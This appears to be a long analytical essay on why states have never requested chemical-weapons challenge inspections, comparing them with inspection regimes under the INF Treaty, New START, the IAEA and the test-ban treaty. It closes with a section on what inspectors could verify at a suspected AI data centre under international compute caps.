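The current accusation against Iran would be harder to check. *Donald Trump should fund OPCW amid Iran chemical weapons threat* (Andrea Stricker and Gregory Koblentz, The Jerusalem Post, 2026) says the United States now believes that Iran is developing aerosols of drugs such as fentanyl for use in battle and against its own people. Hospitals use fentanyl as a painkiller, and a weapons programme could be small, so there might be an innocent explanation for everything inspectors found in a laboratory.

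### Retaliation and the President's power to refuse

Iran responded to the 2003 accusation by denying that it had chemical weapons and accusing the United States of violating the treaty, partly through the law Congress had passed to implement it.

Iran's criticism of the 1998 act had some merit. The act allows the President to refuse an inspection of any American facility if the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The convention gives members no right to refuse, so, as Asada notes, a President who used this power to refuse a challenge inspection would put the United States in breach.

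A state that requests a challenge inspection could face one in return. If the United States demanded an inspection in Iran and the inspectors found nothing, Iran could request one at an American military laboratory. The President would then have to admit the inspectors or break the treaty that the United States had just tried to enforce. Cuba could also request an inspection at Guantánamo Bay. Asada concludes that the United States would be legally obliged to accept an inspection there even if Cuba had asked for it, and that Cuba, as the host country, would gladly help.

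Greengarden, then a law student at Georgetown, proposes that several countries make the request together, so that none of them is the obvious target for retaliation. That might help politically, but Iran could still single out the United States. Greengarden also expects the Executive Council to block a retaliatory request as frivolous or abusive. This is too optimistic, because the red-light rule would protect Iran's request as much as the American one.

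The harm from a retaliatory inspection is easy to exaggerate. In British trials, managed access worked even at sensitive sites. Britain still has not requested a challenge inspection, so fear of retaliation cannot be the whole explanation. That fear matters more for the United States, because its 1998 law could lead it to violate the treaty if it were inspected.

### What a powerful ally can block

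A suspected state's allies would find it hard to stop a challenge inspection. Greengarden counted twelve Council members that had condemned Syria's use of chemical weapons and supported the April 2018 strikes. The United States could not have voted on its own request, but the other eleven were enough to keep the Council from blocking it.

Allies can help an accused state much more after an inspection than before it. They can deny the OPCW's Executive Council the votes to find a violation, and a permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto sanctions. When Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons in 2013, the Security Council resolved that if anyone used such weapons there, it would impose measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and military force. The attacks continued, but in 2017 Russia vetoed sanctions over them and later that year vetoed the renewal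 of a joint UN–OPCW team that had been identifying those responsible.

Even an inspection that found a violation might have had no consequences for the violator. This would discourage an accuser whose main aim was punishment, and the explanation fits the Syrian case well. After the Salisbury poisoning, Britain suspected Russia, which could veto Security Council action against itself. Britain would also have had to choose a site in Russia for the inspectors to visit.

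### The stigma of asking first

Many developing countries see a challenge inspection as a last resort. India told the OPCW that nobody could seriously argue for making entry into another's house a "casual, routine, repetitive activity". China, Iran and Russia have argued that a member must exhaust every form of consultation first. But the treaty says only that members "should, whenever possible" try to clarify a matter first. The European Union has pointed out that an earlier draft said "shall" and that the negotiators weakened it. Still, a government that requests an inspection knows that many others will regard the request as aggressive.

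The longer members go without a request, the more attention the first one will attract. Bertha predicts great political and media interest, and expectations that the inspectors may be unable to meet. Tucker warned in 2002 that the first inspection would set the tone for later ones, and that a badly run one could damage the treaty's credibility. A cautious government might reasonably prefer to let another state go first.

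Some countries tried to create a milder option. In 1989 Britain proposed "ad hoc" inspections, which any member could start without accusing anyone of a violation. According to Asada, developing countries thought these inspections were too similar to challenge inspections and did not want more inspectors in their factories. In 2000 South Africa suggested a purely technical visit, somewhere between a routine inspection and a challenge inspection. It argued that challenge inspections were too "politically loaded" and would probably be used little.

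The United States seemed ready to request a challenge inspection despite the stigma. In January 2002 John Bolton, then the State Department's senior arms control official, said that such inspections might sometimes be the best way to resolve a concern, and he rejected the idea that requesting one was an abuse of power. Fifteen months later the United States publicly accused Iran of having chemical weapons and raised concerns about Sudan, but it did not request an inspection of either.

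Stigma probably discourages requests between countries on reasonable terms, but it doesn't explain well why open enemies have held back. The United States called Iran a violator in front of the other members, Britain expelled Russian diplomats, and three Western governments bombed Syria. An inspection request would have been no more hostile than any of these.

### Bombing Barzah instead of inspecting it

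Governments have also had other ways to pursue their suspicions. Mathews says that by the mid-2000s several had resolved their concerns through the treaty's clarification procedures. For Syria, members created new missions outside the treaty's standard procedures.

The OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission in 2014 to establish whether anyone had used toxic chemicals in Syria. The convention already had a procedure for investigating alleged attacks, but under Article X it starts with a request from the country under attack. Greengarden points out that Syria was not going to ask for an investigation of itself. In November 2016 the Executive Council also ordered inspections twice a year at Barzah, a research centre near Damascus. The centre belonged to a government agency that the US Treasury held responsible for developing unconventional weapons.

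The first inspection at Barzah was delayed. On 19 January 2017 the OPCW told Syria that a team would come on 29 January. Two days before the team was due to leave, Syria asked for a postponement, citing security. The inspectors entered the site on 25 February, more than five weeks after the first notice, and did not see every area. By March 2018, after a second inspection, the OPCW had found no listed chemicals in its samples from Barzah and no forbidden activity.

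On 7 April 2018 a helicopter dropped a cylinder of chlorine on an apartment building in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus, and killed about 43 people. A week later the United States, Britain and France attacked three sites in response, aiming 76 missiles at one of them, Barzah. Paul Walker of the environmental group Green Cross International asked why the United States had not requested a challenge inspection if its intelligence was good enough to choose targets.

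Greengarden argues that the United States should have requested a challenge inspection at Barzah. Inspectors could have entered within about five days of the formal notice rather than five weeks, and the United States could have sent an observer. On the timetable in the Arvania example, a request on the morning of 8 April would have got inspectors inside by 14 April, the day of the strikes.

It is unclear what inspectors would have found at Barzah. Greengarden suspects that the centre held chlorine, but drug makers use chlorine, and Syrian scientists said that the centre made medicines. A few cylinders would have proved little unless inspectors could connect them to the attacks. A clean result would have been the third in a row and would have removed the case for bombing the building. That possibility was a good reason to inspect Barzah before destroying it, but it also gave a government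 set on punishing Syria a good reason not to request an inspection.

The strikes were meant to punish the attack on Douma and discourage another, which an inspection could not have done. But the Pentagon admitted that Syria probably still had some ability to use chemical weapons after the strikes.

The special missions produced results. The Fact-Finding Mission could not enter Douma until almost a week after it reached Syria, but it concluded that someone had used a chlorine-based chemical there. In 2018, OPCW members set up a team to name the perpetrators. AFP's *Western powers seek condemnation of Syria over sarin attacks* (2020) reported the team's first finding, that Syria's air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the village of Lataminah in March 2017. Members suspended Syria's voting rights at the OPCW in 2021. By July 2026 Syria had a new government, and members restored those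 rights that month, as Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reported.

These missions were politically easier than a challenge inspection because no single government had to make the accusation. They dealt mainly with attacks that had already happened and were less effective at finding the weapons Syria had hidden since 2013. In May 2026, well over a year after the fall of Bashar al-Assad, the OPCW confirmed the discovery of dozens of undeclared chemical weapons. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reported that the authorities had since destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014. Stricker and Koblentz say 19 questions about Syria's declaration are still open.

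A challenge inspection at the right depot might have found some of these weapons years earlier, but any foreign government that may have known which depot to inspect did not ask the OPCW for an inspection.

### An inspectorate short of money

Money could discourage a state from requesting a challenge inspection now, but it does not explain why none has done so in 29 years. In the 2002 workshop scenario, the OPCW's only separate fund for a challenge inspection was an account for analysing samples, so it would have had to cancel some routine inspections of chemical plants to cover the cost.

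The OPCW is now struggling to pay for its ordinary work. In November 2026, Director-General Sabrina Dallafior told members that it was missing a quarter of its annual budget of €83 million, or about $91 million (Deutsch, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, 2026). Stricker and Koblentz write that the United States had paid only about 20% of the $17 million it owed for the year. The unpaid $13.6 million would be about three-fifths of the gap, so other members must be behind too.

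An advisory body warned in July that the OPCW might have to cancel or postpone inspections worldwide, and by October the organisation had used up an emergency reserve. Dallafior, the head of the OPCW, told staff that operations would pause in December while managers assessed the situation. Kommersant reported her warning that operations might stop altogether from 1 January (*Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января*, 2026). *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) criticises Washington for halting funding to find and destroy chemical weapons just as Syria is making progress.

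The treaty would still oblige the OPCW to send a team if a member requested a challenge inspection this winter. A rich accuser could presumably offer to pay, but the accused would then say its enemy had bought the inspection. The shortfall is particularly awkward for the United States, which has not paid for the inspectors and may soon want them. According to Stricker and Koblentz, Israel reportedly warned Washington in November that Iran was considering using chemical weapons, possibly in response to a new American and Israeli attack.

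### Does an unused right still deter?

A government can be deterred by an inspection that never happens, as long as it thinks one might. Suppose it would gain G from secretly keeping chemical weapons and lose L if caught, and that its chance of being caught is p. Cheating is a bad bet when the expected loss is greater than the expected gain:

pL > (1 − p)G

L must therefore be more than (1 − p)/p times G. A challenge inspection catches the cheat only if another government requests one and the inspectors find something, so p is the chance of a request multiplied by the chance of discovery.

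| Chance of a request | Chance of discovery if inspectors come | Chance of being caught (p) | Cheating is a bad bet if L is more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 3% | 32 times G |
| 5% | 100% | 5% | 19 times G |
| 20% | 60% | 12% | 7.3 times G |
| 50% | 60% | 30% | 2.3 times G |

If the chance of another state requesting an inspection is 5%, even perfect inspectors would deter only a government that stood to lose at least 19 times as much from being caught as it could gain from cheating. Ordinary inspectors would deter cheating far more effectively if the chance of a request were 50%. In this range, making states more willing to request inspections would increase deterrence more than improving the inspectors' chemical analysis.

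Britain made the same argument without calculations, telling other members that challenge inspections would deter better if governments used them regularly and visibly where they had serious concerns. Some of the officials and analysts Tucker cited in 2002 feared that the right to request an inspection would lose all political credibility if nobody used it soon, and Bertha had the same worry in 2021.

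Asada considers the lack of requests a serious problem, but also thinks that the existence of a right to inspect any site at short notice makes cheating harder. A cheating government that takes the right seriously has to spread out its stocks, keep false records and practise clearing buildings, which makes cheating less attractive even if inspectors never come. The government also cannot be sure that its rivals will stay passive, because a large and well-documented violation might persuade one of them to request an inspection.

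Exercises help to keep the threat of a challenge inspection believable. The OPCW has run many mock inspections and keeps trained inspectors ready. By 2002 at least eight countries, including India and Pakistan, had held trial inspections. Those who think a believable threat is enough can also argue that routine use would have drawbacks, since governments might request inspections to harass their rivals.

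Exercises mainly improve the chance that inspectors would discover a violation, but the bigger weakness is the low chance that a state will request an inspection. Exercises are also easier than real inspections. The hosts of the early trials had agreed to take part, and the teams had about ten people, while a large chemical complex might need thirty. Britain has the better argument, because a government deciding whether to cheat will give more weight to 29 years without a request than to a successful exercise in a friendly country.

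The calculation leaves out other ways a cheating state could be caught, such as through defectors, satellites or intercepted messages. These raise p, so a cheat is less safe than the first row of the table suggests, even if the inspection right goes unused. The 5% figure is also a guess, and nobody can count the governments that considered a chemical weapons programme and decided against it.

More frequent requests would also do little if the penalty for being caught stayed small. Assad's government kept using chemical weapons after OPCW teams began investigating its attacks, and after the United States bombed one of its air bases in 2017. Russia was protecting it in the Security Council and it had a civil war to win, so its L may well have been less than 2.3 times its G, in which case even a 50% chance of a request would not have deterred it. Regular inspections would probably have more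 effect on a government with no powerful ally and less at stake.

Asada suggests that one member request a challenge inspection in a friendly country over a small technical doubt, so that members get used to the procedure. He admits this would be irregular but thinks the treaty's wording is broad enough to allow it, because a request only has to concern "possible non-compliance". A friendly inspection would make the next request less shocking and show whether the OPCW could keep to the timetable. It would show little about whether a government was willing to challenge an enemy, which is what a potential cheat most needs to know.

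## Have on-demand inspections worked under other treaties?

Inspectors have made hundreds of on-demand visits under other agreements. Most took place where each side had a yearly quota, or where an international agency asked for access and no rival government had to make an accusation. These inspections have worked much less well when the suspected state had something to hide. In 1993 North Korea refused to let the IAEA inspect two suspected nuclear waste sites, and a month later it announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

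### An exercise near Minsk

During the Cold War, each side in Europe worried that the other might disguise preparations for an attack as a training exercise. In September 1986, 35 states, including the United States, the Soviet Union and nearly every country in Europe, agreed to announce large exercises 42 days in advance and to let each other check them. The *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe [CSCE], 1986) covered exercises with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. It was a political commitment, not a treaty.

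Any of the 35 states could demand an inspection in another state if it doubted that state's compliance. It had to give reasons, but the other state could not delay the inspection by disputing them. The host had to reply within 24 hours and admit up to four inspectors to the country within 36 hours of the request. The inspectors then had 48 hours to survey the area from the ground or the air, using their own maps, cameras and binoculars. The host could keep them out of military installations and vehicles, but it could not use restricted areas to hide an exercise. These limits on access did little harm because 36 hours was too short a time to hide 300 tanks.

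Each state had to accept up to three inspections a year, with at most one from any other state. The quota protected states from harassment, but it also meant that a state could have three allies inspect it in January and then refuse everyone else for the rest of the year. A statement attached to the document recorded that the participants would not use their alliances in this way.

The Soviet Union had long treated foreign inspectors as spies. At the end of August 1986, it sent Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of its general staff, to tell the Stockholm conference that it would accept inspections on its territory. Moscow had never before agreed to automatic inspections of conventional forces deep inside the country, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*.

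In late August 1987, four American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk, the first use of the new right to inspect on demand. That October, Soviet officers inspected a NATO exercise in Turkey. Both governments probably wanted to establish early on that the right worked, which is close to what Asada suggests for chemical weapons. Neither seems to have expected to catch the other preparing for war. Further requests were unremarkable after these first inspections.

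### A yearly quota of missile inspections

The INF Treaty went further the following year by allowing short-notice inspections that required no suspicion of a violation and no stated reason. The United States and the Soviet Union could each make 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. Inspectors gave at least 16 hours' notice of their arrival but named the site only after landing, and the host then had nine hours to get them there.

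The first of these visits took place in September 1988, when ten Soviet inspectors landed at Rhein-Main Air Base in West Germany (Associated Press, *Soviets, Adhering to INF Treaty, Make Surprise Tour of U.S. Base*, 1988). By then both sides had some practice. In late July, less than a month after the first inspection under the treaty, the American inspection chief, Roland Lajoie, said that his teams had completed about 50 opening inspections and the Soviets 13, according to FAS. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how thirty Americans lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

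These short-notice inspections covered only sites that the two governments had listed. American negotiators had also wanted to inspect undeclared sites, but they dropped the idea in August 1987, when it became likely that the Soviets would agree and want to visit undeclared American sites. START, which was in force from 1994 to 2009, had larger quotas but was almost as restrictive. Either side could request a special visit to an undeclared site, but the other side could refuse.

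New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year with 32 hours' notice, ten of them at bases with missiles or bombers ready for use. At a missile base, the inspectors picked one missile, and the host opened its front end so that they could count the warheads, which stayed covered. Doing this once is a weak test. If one missile in ten carried an extra warhead, a single random pick would have a 10% chance of finding one, but ten picks would have about a 65% chance. A government tempted to cheat also knew that the inspectors would be back the next year.

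The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections between 2011 and March 2020, when the pandemic interrupted them. The full quota for nine years would be 324, so they used nearly all the inspections they were allowed. In August 2022 Russia told the United States that it was exempting all its sites from inspection, and the inspections never resumed. Russia blamed sanctions and travel restrictions, which it said kept its own inspectors from working.

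A quota also does not help with a dispute that the inspections were not designed to settle. The INF inspections had ended by the time of the 9M729 dispute, but extending them might have changed little. Podvig and Woolf point out that the negotiators designed the inspections to check the removal of existing missiles, not the characteristics of new ones. They also say that the treaty defined a cruise missile's range rather vaguely.

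### The IAEA at a day's notice

The IAEA's routine inspections once concentrated on nuclear material that governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme while passing these inspections. In 1997 the IAEA's members approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. More than 140 states have since brought one into force.

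Under the protocol, the IAEA can ask for "complementary access" with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if inspectors are already at the site. It might do this to check that a building at a declared nuclear site contains no undeclared material, or to look into a discrepancy in the state's paperwork, though it normally has to let the state explain a discrepancy first. The state can use managed access to protect its secrets. If it cannot let the agency take environmental samples at an undeclared location, it must try to satisfy the agency in another way, for instance at a neighbouring location. There is no quota for these visits, but the IAEA may not use them to systematically check everything a state declares.

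Complementary access has become ordinary. The IAEA used it 140 times between July 2021 and June 2022, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project. The agency also made 2,262 inspections and 676 checks of the design of nuclear plants in that period, so about one field visit in 22 was for complementary access. Because so many states receive these visits, it is hard to treat one as an accusation.

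The IAEA's staff also decide for themselves where to go, while a chemical weapons challenge inspection happens only if a government requests it. The protocol's main weakness is that it works only if a state accepts it and keeps to it. Iran applied it voluntarily for five years and stopped in February 2021, when it wanted relief from American sanctions.

### North Korea and the gloves that didn't match

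The IAEA has an older and stronger right, which applies even to states without an Additional Protocol. It can make a special inspection if the information a state has provided is "not adequate" for the agency to do its job. *U.N. Nuclear Inspection*, a January 1992 Los Angeles Times article, reported about half a dozen special inspections in the previous twenty years. But Hans Blix, then the head of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council in 1993 that none of them had been at an undeclared site (IAEA, 1993). He was explaining why the agency had tried to inspect two such sites in North Korea.

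North Korea gave the IAEA its first list of nuclear material in May 1992. North Korea said it had separated a small quantity of plutonium once, in 1990, from damaged fuel rods. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the liquid waste from the process, and by July the results no longer matched that account. One form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so chemists can estimate when someone last purified a sample. The IAEA's analyses suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times.

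The waste did not come from the plutonium that North Korea had shown the inspectors. Blix compared the plutonium and the waste to "two gloves which don't match". North Korea must have had other plutonium that matched the waste, and other waste that matched the plutonium. The inspectors could not tell from the samples whether the missing plutonium came to grams or kilograms. A few kilograms would be no bigger than a fist, but Blix said that each kilogram left about 200 cubic metres of waste, so the IAEA looked for the waste.

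In September North Korea let two IAEA officials visit a building near the plutonium plant. Their hosts told them it had one storey, and they saw only military equipment. Satellite pictures taken during construction had shown a lower storey that appeared to be for nuclear waste. Landscaping now hid it. Pictures from that autumn showed workers burying a second site, removing its road and planting trees and shrubs. The site's layout closely resembled a waste site near Baghdad that the IAEA knew.

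North Korea objected to the IAEA's use of the pictures, which the United States had supplied. IAEA Bulletin (1997) reports that some other members also did not want the agency to go on "fishing expeditions" or rely on other countries' intelligence. The objection was weak in this case because the agency's own samples had already raised the doubt, and the pictures only suggested where to look.

Blix first tried to avoid a formal demand. A North Korean minister had invited IAEA officials to see any site they liked, so in late November Blix asked for a visit on those terms, which seemed "less dramatic" than a special inspection. The minister did not refuse, but the visit never happened. More talks in Pyongyang in January also failed. On 9 February 1993, seven months after the discrepancies appeared, Blix requested a special inspection of both sites.

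North Korea answered that the sites were military and unrelated to nuclear work. Under its agreement with the IAEA, access to extra sites normally required its consent, but the agency's Board could override this by declaring an inspection "essential and urgent". The Board met in closed session and saw the satellite pictures. According to an oral history published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, the Board had never before received such a presentation about a particular state. On 25 February it decided without a vote to call for access.

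On 10 March North Korea said that it could not consider receiving inspectors, because a joint American and South Korean military exercise had put it in a "state of semi-war". Two days later it announced its withdrawal from the NPT. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), Blix offered to discuss ways of protecting military secrets at the two sites, as long as inspectors could still take samples. North Korea would not discuss a special inspection. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, which in May called on it to comply.

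North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June but did not open the sites. In May 1994 it hurriedly removed the fuel from its reactor in a way that destroyed evidence of how long the rods had been inside, and therefore how much plutonium it could have made. The Agreed Framework ended the crisis that October but postponed full IAEA checks until important parts of the promised new reactors were ready for delivery. The agency held 17 rounds of technical talks with North Korea but made no progress on the main questions. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The IAEA never established how much plutonium North Korea had made before 1992.

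The request for a special inspection turned a technical discrepancy into a formal finding within two months. The samples contributed more to this result than the refusal did. A refusal alone does not prove a violation, since North Korea also refused access to the tunnels at Kumchang-ni for months, and they were empty.

### Romania asks for an inspection

Less than a year before the demand to North Korea, a special inspection in Romania went smoothly. Romania's new government requested the inspection on 29 April 1992, after discovering that the communist regime overthrown in 1989 had done secret plutonium research. The inspectors confirmed that scientists had separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in December 1985, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1992). The separation had broken Romania's agreement with the IAEA. The Board reported it to the Security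 Council for information, but also thanked Romania and said it was satisfied.

Seven weeks passed between the request and Blix's report, and the Belfer Center, a Harvard research institute, notes that the matter did not make headlines. Romania's government could blame its predecessors and had good reason to show that it was different, so its case offers little guidance on how to deal with a government that is still hiding something.

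The IAEA has been reluctant to demand a special inspection since 1993. Carnegie Endowment (2009) blamed the crisis with North Korea for this and urged the agency to demand one in Syria, where Israel had bombed a suspected secret reactor in 2007. The Mail & Guardian's *UN nuclear agency mulls more 'special inspections'* (2010) reported that in November 2010 the IAEA's head of inspections, Herman Nackaerts, called them "a normal tool" that the agency should use more often. The agency did not use one in Syria, but its Board still found the country in non-compliance in 2011.

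That decision suggests the IAEA could sometimes reach a finding without first being refused a special inspection. But the long gap has made special inspections look like a last resort, much as a lack of requests has for chemical weapons challenge inspections. The agency mostly appeals for access instead. In October 2026 its current head, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that Iran was legally obliged to give access to its bombed nuclear sites, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

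### An inspection right that nobody can use yet

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has detailed rules for inspections, but it is not in force. Kommersant reported that 179 states had ratified it by September 2026. It can take effect only when all 44 states it names as having nuclear technology have ratified it, and the United States, China, India and several others never have. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

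If the treaty took effect, any member could request an inspection after a suspicious event. It could rely on the treaty's worldwide network of sensors, its own satellites and instruments, or both. The Executive Council would have 96 hours to decide, and at least 30 of its 51 members would have to vote in favour. China had wanted a two-thirds majority, or 34 votes. Under the final rule, 22 members could stop an inspection by voting against it, abstaining or staying away. The accused state could not refuse an approved inspection, though it could restrict access to sensitive places.

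The inspectors would arrive within six days of the request and search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. Speed matters because an underground explosion's small aftershocks soon die away, and some of the radioactive gases that may seep to the surface lose half their radioactivity in days. The inspectors could stay for 60 days, and for another 70 with the Council's approval. They would need a separate majority vote to drill for samples.

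The organisation preparing for the treaty practises these searches. In 2014 it took about 150 tonnes of equipment to Jordan for a five-week exercise. It held another in Namibia in November 2026, with about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, according to Kommersant. Such exercises can test the equipment in a desert, but they can't show whether 30 governments would vote to send it to China.

*UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that in late 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of secret nuclear tests, which both deny. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a State Department official, alleged that China had conducted one test on 22 June 2020. The test ban organisation answered that its sensors had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear explosion at that time. This did not settle the matter, because a small explosion in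 a large underground cavity shakes the ground much less than it otherwise would.

Without a right to inspect, the United States has tried other methods. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the American and Chinese governments had been quietly holding talks. Trevithick (2026) reports in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that American scientists also set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how to recognise a muffled nuclear test. Atwood and Winkie (2026) report in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that by October Washington was pushing for the two countries to visit each other's nuclear sites.

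Reciprocal visits are a sensible idea, since China would get something in return and would not have to admit anything. They would probably not settle what happened in 2020, because the short-lived gases disappeared long ago and inspectors would need to drill in the right place to find anything that remained. An inspection within six days would have had a much better chance, but the United States would have needed to ratify the treaty first.

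### Clarification without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and has no inspectors. A member that suspects a violation can request a meeting of all the parties. Two governments have done so, and neither meeting reached a conclusion.

Cuba requested the first formal consultative meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention in 1997. It accused the United States of dropping *Thrips palmi*, an insect that destroys crops, from an American government plane that had crossed the island in October 1996. The United States said the pilot had released smoke to make the plane visible to a Cuban airliner. Treaty members met in Geneva that August, heard both sides and later sent in written opinions. In December the British chairman reported that they could not reach a definite conclusion, because the subject was technically complex and too much time had passed.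 The insect was already present on neighbouring islands, so it could have reached Cuba without a deliberate release.

Russia asked for the second meeting in June 2022, four months after invading Ukraine. It accused the United States of supporting biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. The American and Ukrainian delegations answered that the laboratories did ordinary public health work. The meeting took place in September and ended without consensus. Russia then asked the Security Council to set up an investigation, but the proposal failed on 2 November, with two votes in favour, three against and ten abstentions.

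Both accusers got a meeting within about two months, which is fairly quick. The accused could answer in detail, and Russia failed to persuade most governments at its meeting. But neither meeting could produce new evidence. In 1997 a team that arrived within days might have tested fields under the plane's route and compared them with fields elsewhere. In 2022 inspectors could have visited the laboratories, although they would have had to work in a country that Russia was attacking.

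### Did quotas remove the stigma?

Annual quotas make inspection requests routine, so a government that inspects its rival 18 times every year does not imply an accusation when it returns the following January. Quotas also discourage governments from holding back, because unused visits expire at the end of the year.

The alternative explanation is that states accept inspections when their relations are already improving. Podvig and Woolf report that most experts think US–Soviet relations improved before the INF Treaty and START, and that this made the treaties possible. The timing of the Stockholm agreement fits too, since Akhromeyev's announcement came well over a year after Gorbachev took power. The Los Angeles Times' *‘A Changing Relationship’* quotes Lajoie, the inspection chief, describing "a changing relationship" as he watched Soviet crews destroy missiles.

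Better relations explain well why these inspection rights were created, but not how governments later used them. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the United States imposed sanctions and accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty, yet both countries used their full New START inspection quotas until the pandemic. In the same years, neither requested a chemical weapons challenge inspection of the other, even after the Salisbury poisoning. Relations were equally bad in both cases, so the treaties' rules probably explain much of the difference.

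Part of that difference comes from what the inspectors were looking for. Under New START, they counted declared weapons at declared bases. A challenge inspection would look for something the host denied having, which is bound to cause more offence, with or without a quota. The Stockholm agreement is a better comparison, because its inspections could cover any area where a large exercise might be taking place, and states used them even though they had to state a doubt first. But a properly announced exercise is legal, so being caught holding an unannounced one would have been much less serious than being caught with nerve agent.

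A quota does not protect the right to inspect once a government decides that it has nothing to gain from the agreement. Russia ended the New START inspections six months after invading Ukraine. The agreement that replaced the Stockholm document also failed in February 2022, when Ukraine used it to demand that Russia explain within 48 hours why its troops were massing near the border. Russia did not answer, and invaded less than two weeks later.

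The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University has data on a wider set of agreements, covering the same 99 inspection arrangements that Chennery and colleagues counted. Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that treaties with more than two parties use an international body's inspectors in 47% of their arrangements, compared with 5% for two-party treaties. They attribute the difference to the difficulty of organising hundreds of mutual inspections and the greater credibility of neutral inspectors. All ten clauses that protect satellites and other national technical means from interference, and all seven bans on concealment, are in two-party treaties.

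According to Chennery and colleagues, international inspectors tend to get access to wider areas, while states that inspect each other get a closer look at particular items. This fits the examples of the OPCW, which can search a whole site, and the American officers who counted warheads on a single missile. It may also be why two-party inspections cause less alarm, since the host knows roughly what the visitors will see.

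Andersson Sundén and colleagues also say that challenge inspections go unused when the violator has a powerful protector, so they want anomalies in computing to trigger AI inspections automatically. Syria fits the claim, but the data, which end in 2015, cannot prove it because they show what agreements allow, not how often those provisions were used. North Korea is a partial counterexample. The IAEA demanded an inspection there even though China was North Korea's ally and could have vetoed sanctions in the Security Council. The agency's staff could request the inspection themselves, so no single government had to make the accusation, but the inspectors still did not get into the building.

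The table compares the main regimes with the chemical weapons rules.

| Regime | Who may ask | Notice | Can the host refuse? | Quota | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm Document, 1986 | Any participant with a doubt | Entry within 36 hours of the request | Not within the quota | Host accepts three a year, one per requesting state | First used near Minsk in 1987, then regularly |
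| INF Treaty short-notice inspections | Either side, without giving a reason | 16 hours before arrival | Not at listed sites | 20 a year, later 15, then 10 | Used until 2001 |
| New START | Either side, without giving a reason | 32 hours before arrival | Not at declared sites, except in special circumstances | 18 a year for each side | 328 inspections; none after March 2020 |
| IAEA Additional Protocol | IAEA staff | 24 hours, or two at a site they are already visiting | No, but it can limit access and sometimes offer alternatives | None | 140 visits in 2021–22 |
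| IAEA special inspection | IAEA staff, or the state itself | No fixed period; the two sides consult first | Yes, unless the Board calls the inspection essential and urgent | None | Romania invited one in 1992; North Korea refused one in 1993 |
| Nuclear test ban treaty | Any party, with 30 of 51 Council votes | Arrival within six days of the request | Not once the Council approves | None | Not in force |
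| Biological Weapons Convention meeting | Any party | About two months in practice | No inspection to refuse | None | No conclusion in 1997 or 2022 |
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | Any party, unless 31 of 41 Council members object | 12 hours before arrival, then up to 108 hours before entry | No, but it can limit access | None | Never requested |

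## What could inspectors establish at a suspected data centre?

Inspectors who got inside a suspected data centre could soon tell whether it held AI chips and roughly how many. They would find it much harder to work out what the chips had been computing, and with today's methods they might never be sure.

A state could break a compute cap at a site it never declared, or it could use a declared site for a forbidden training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) treats these as separate problems because each needs different evidence. If an agreement requires states to declare every large group of AI chips, inspectors who find an undeclared group have found a violation, whatever the chips were used for. At a declared site the chips are legal, so inspectors must determine what the operator did with them.

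The difficulty also depends on the cap. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four proposed caps on training, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The lowest comes from a 2025 draft agreement by Aaron Scher and colleagues, which would also require monitoring of groups of more than 16 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit of computing power. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026).

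### What a data centre leaves behind

A large data centre is hard to disguise. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts continuously and fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. The site needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers to remove the heat, and these look out of place on such a small building. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

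Smaller sites are much less conspicuous. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think outsiders could rule out a deliberately hidden site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

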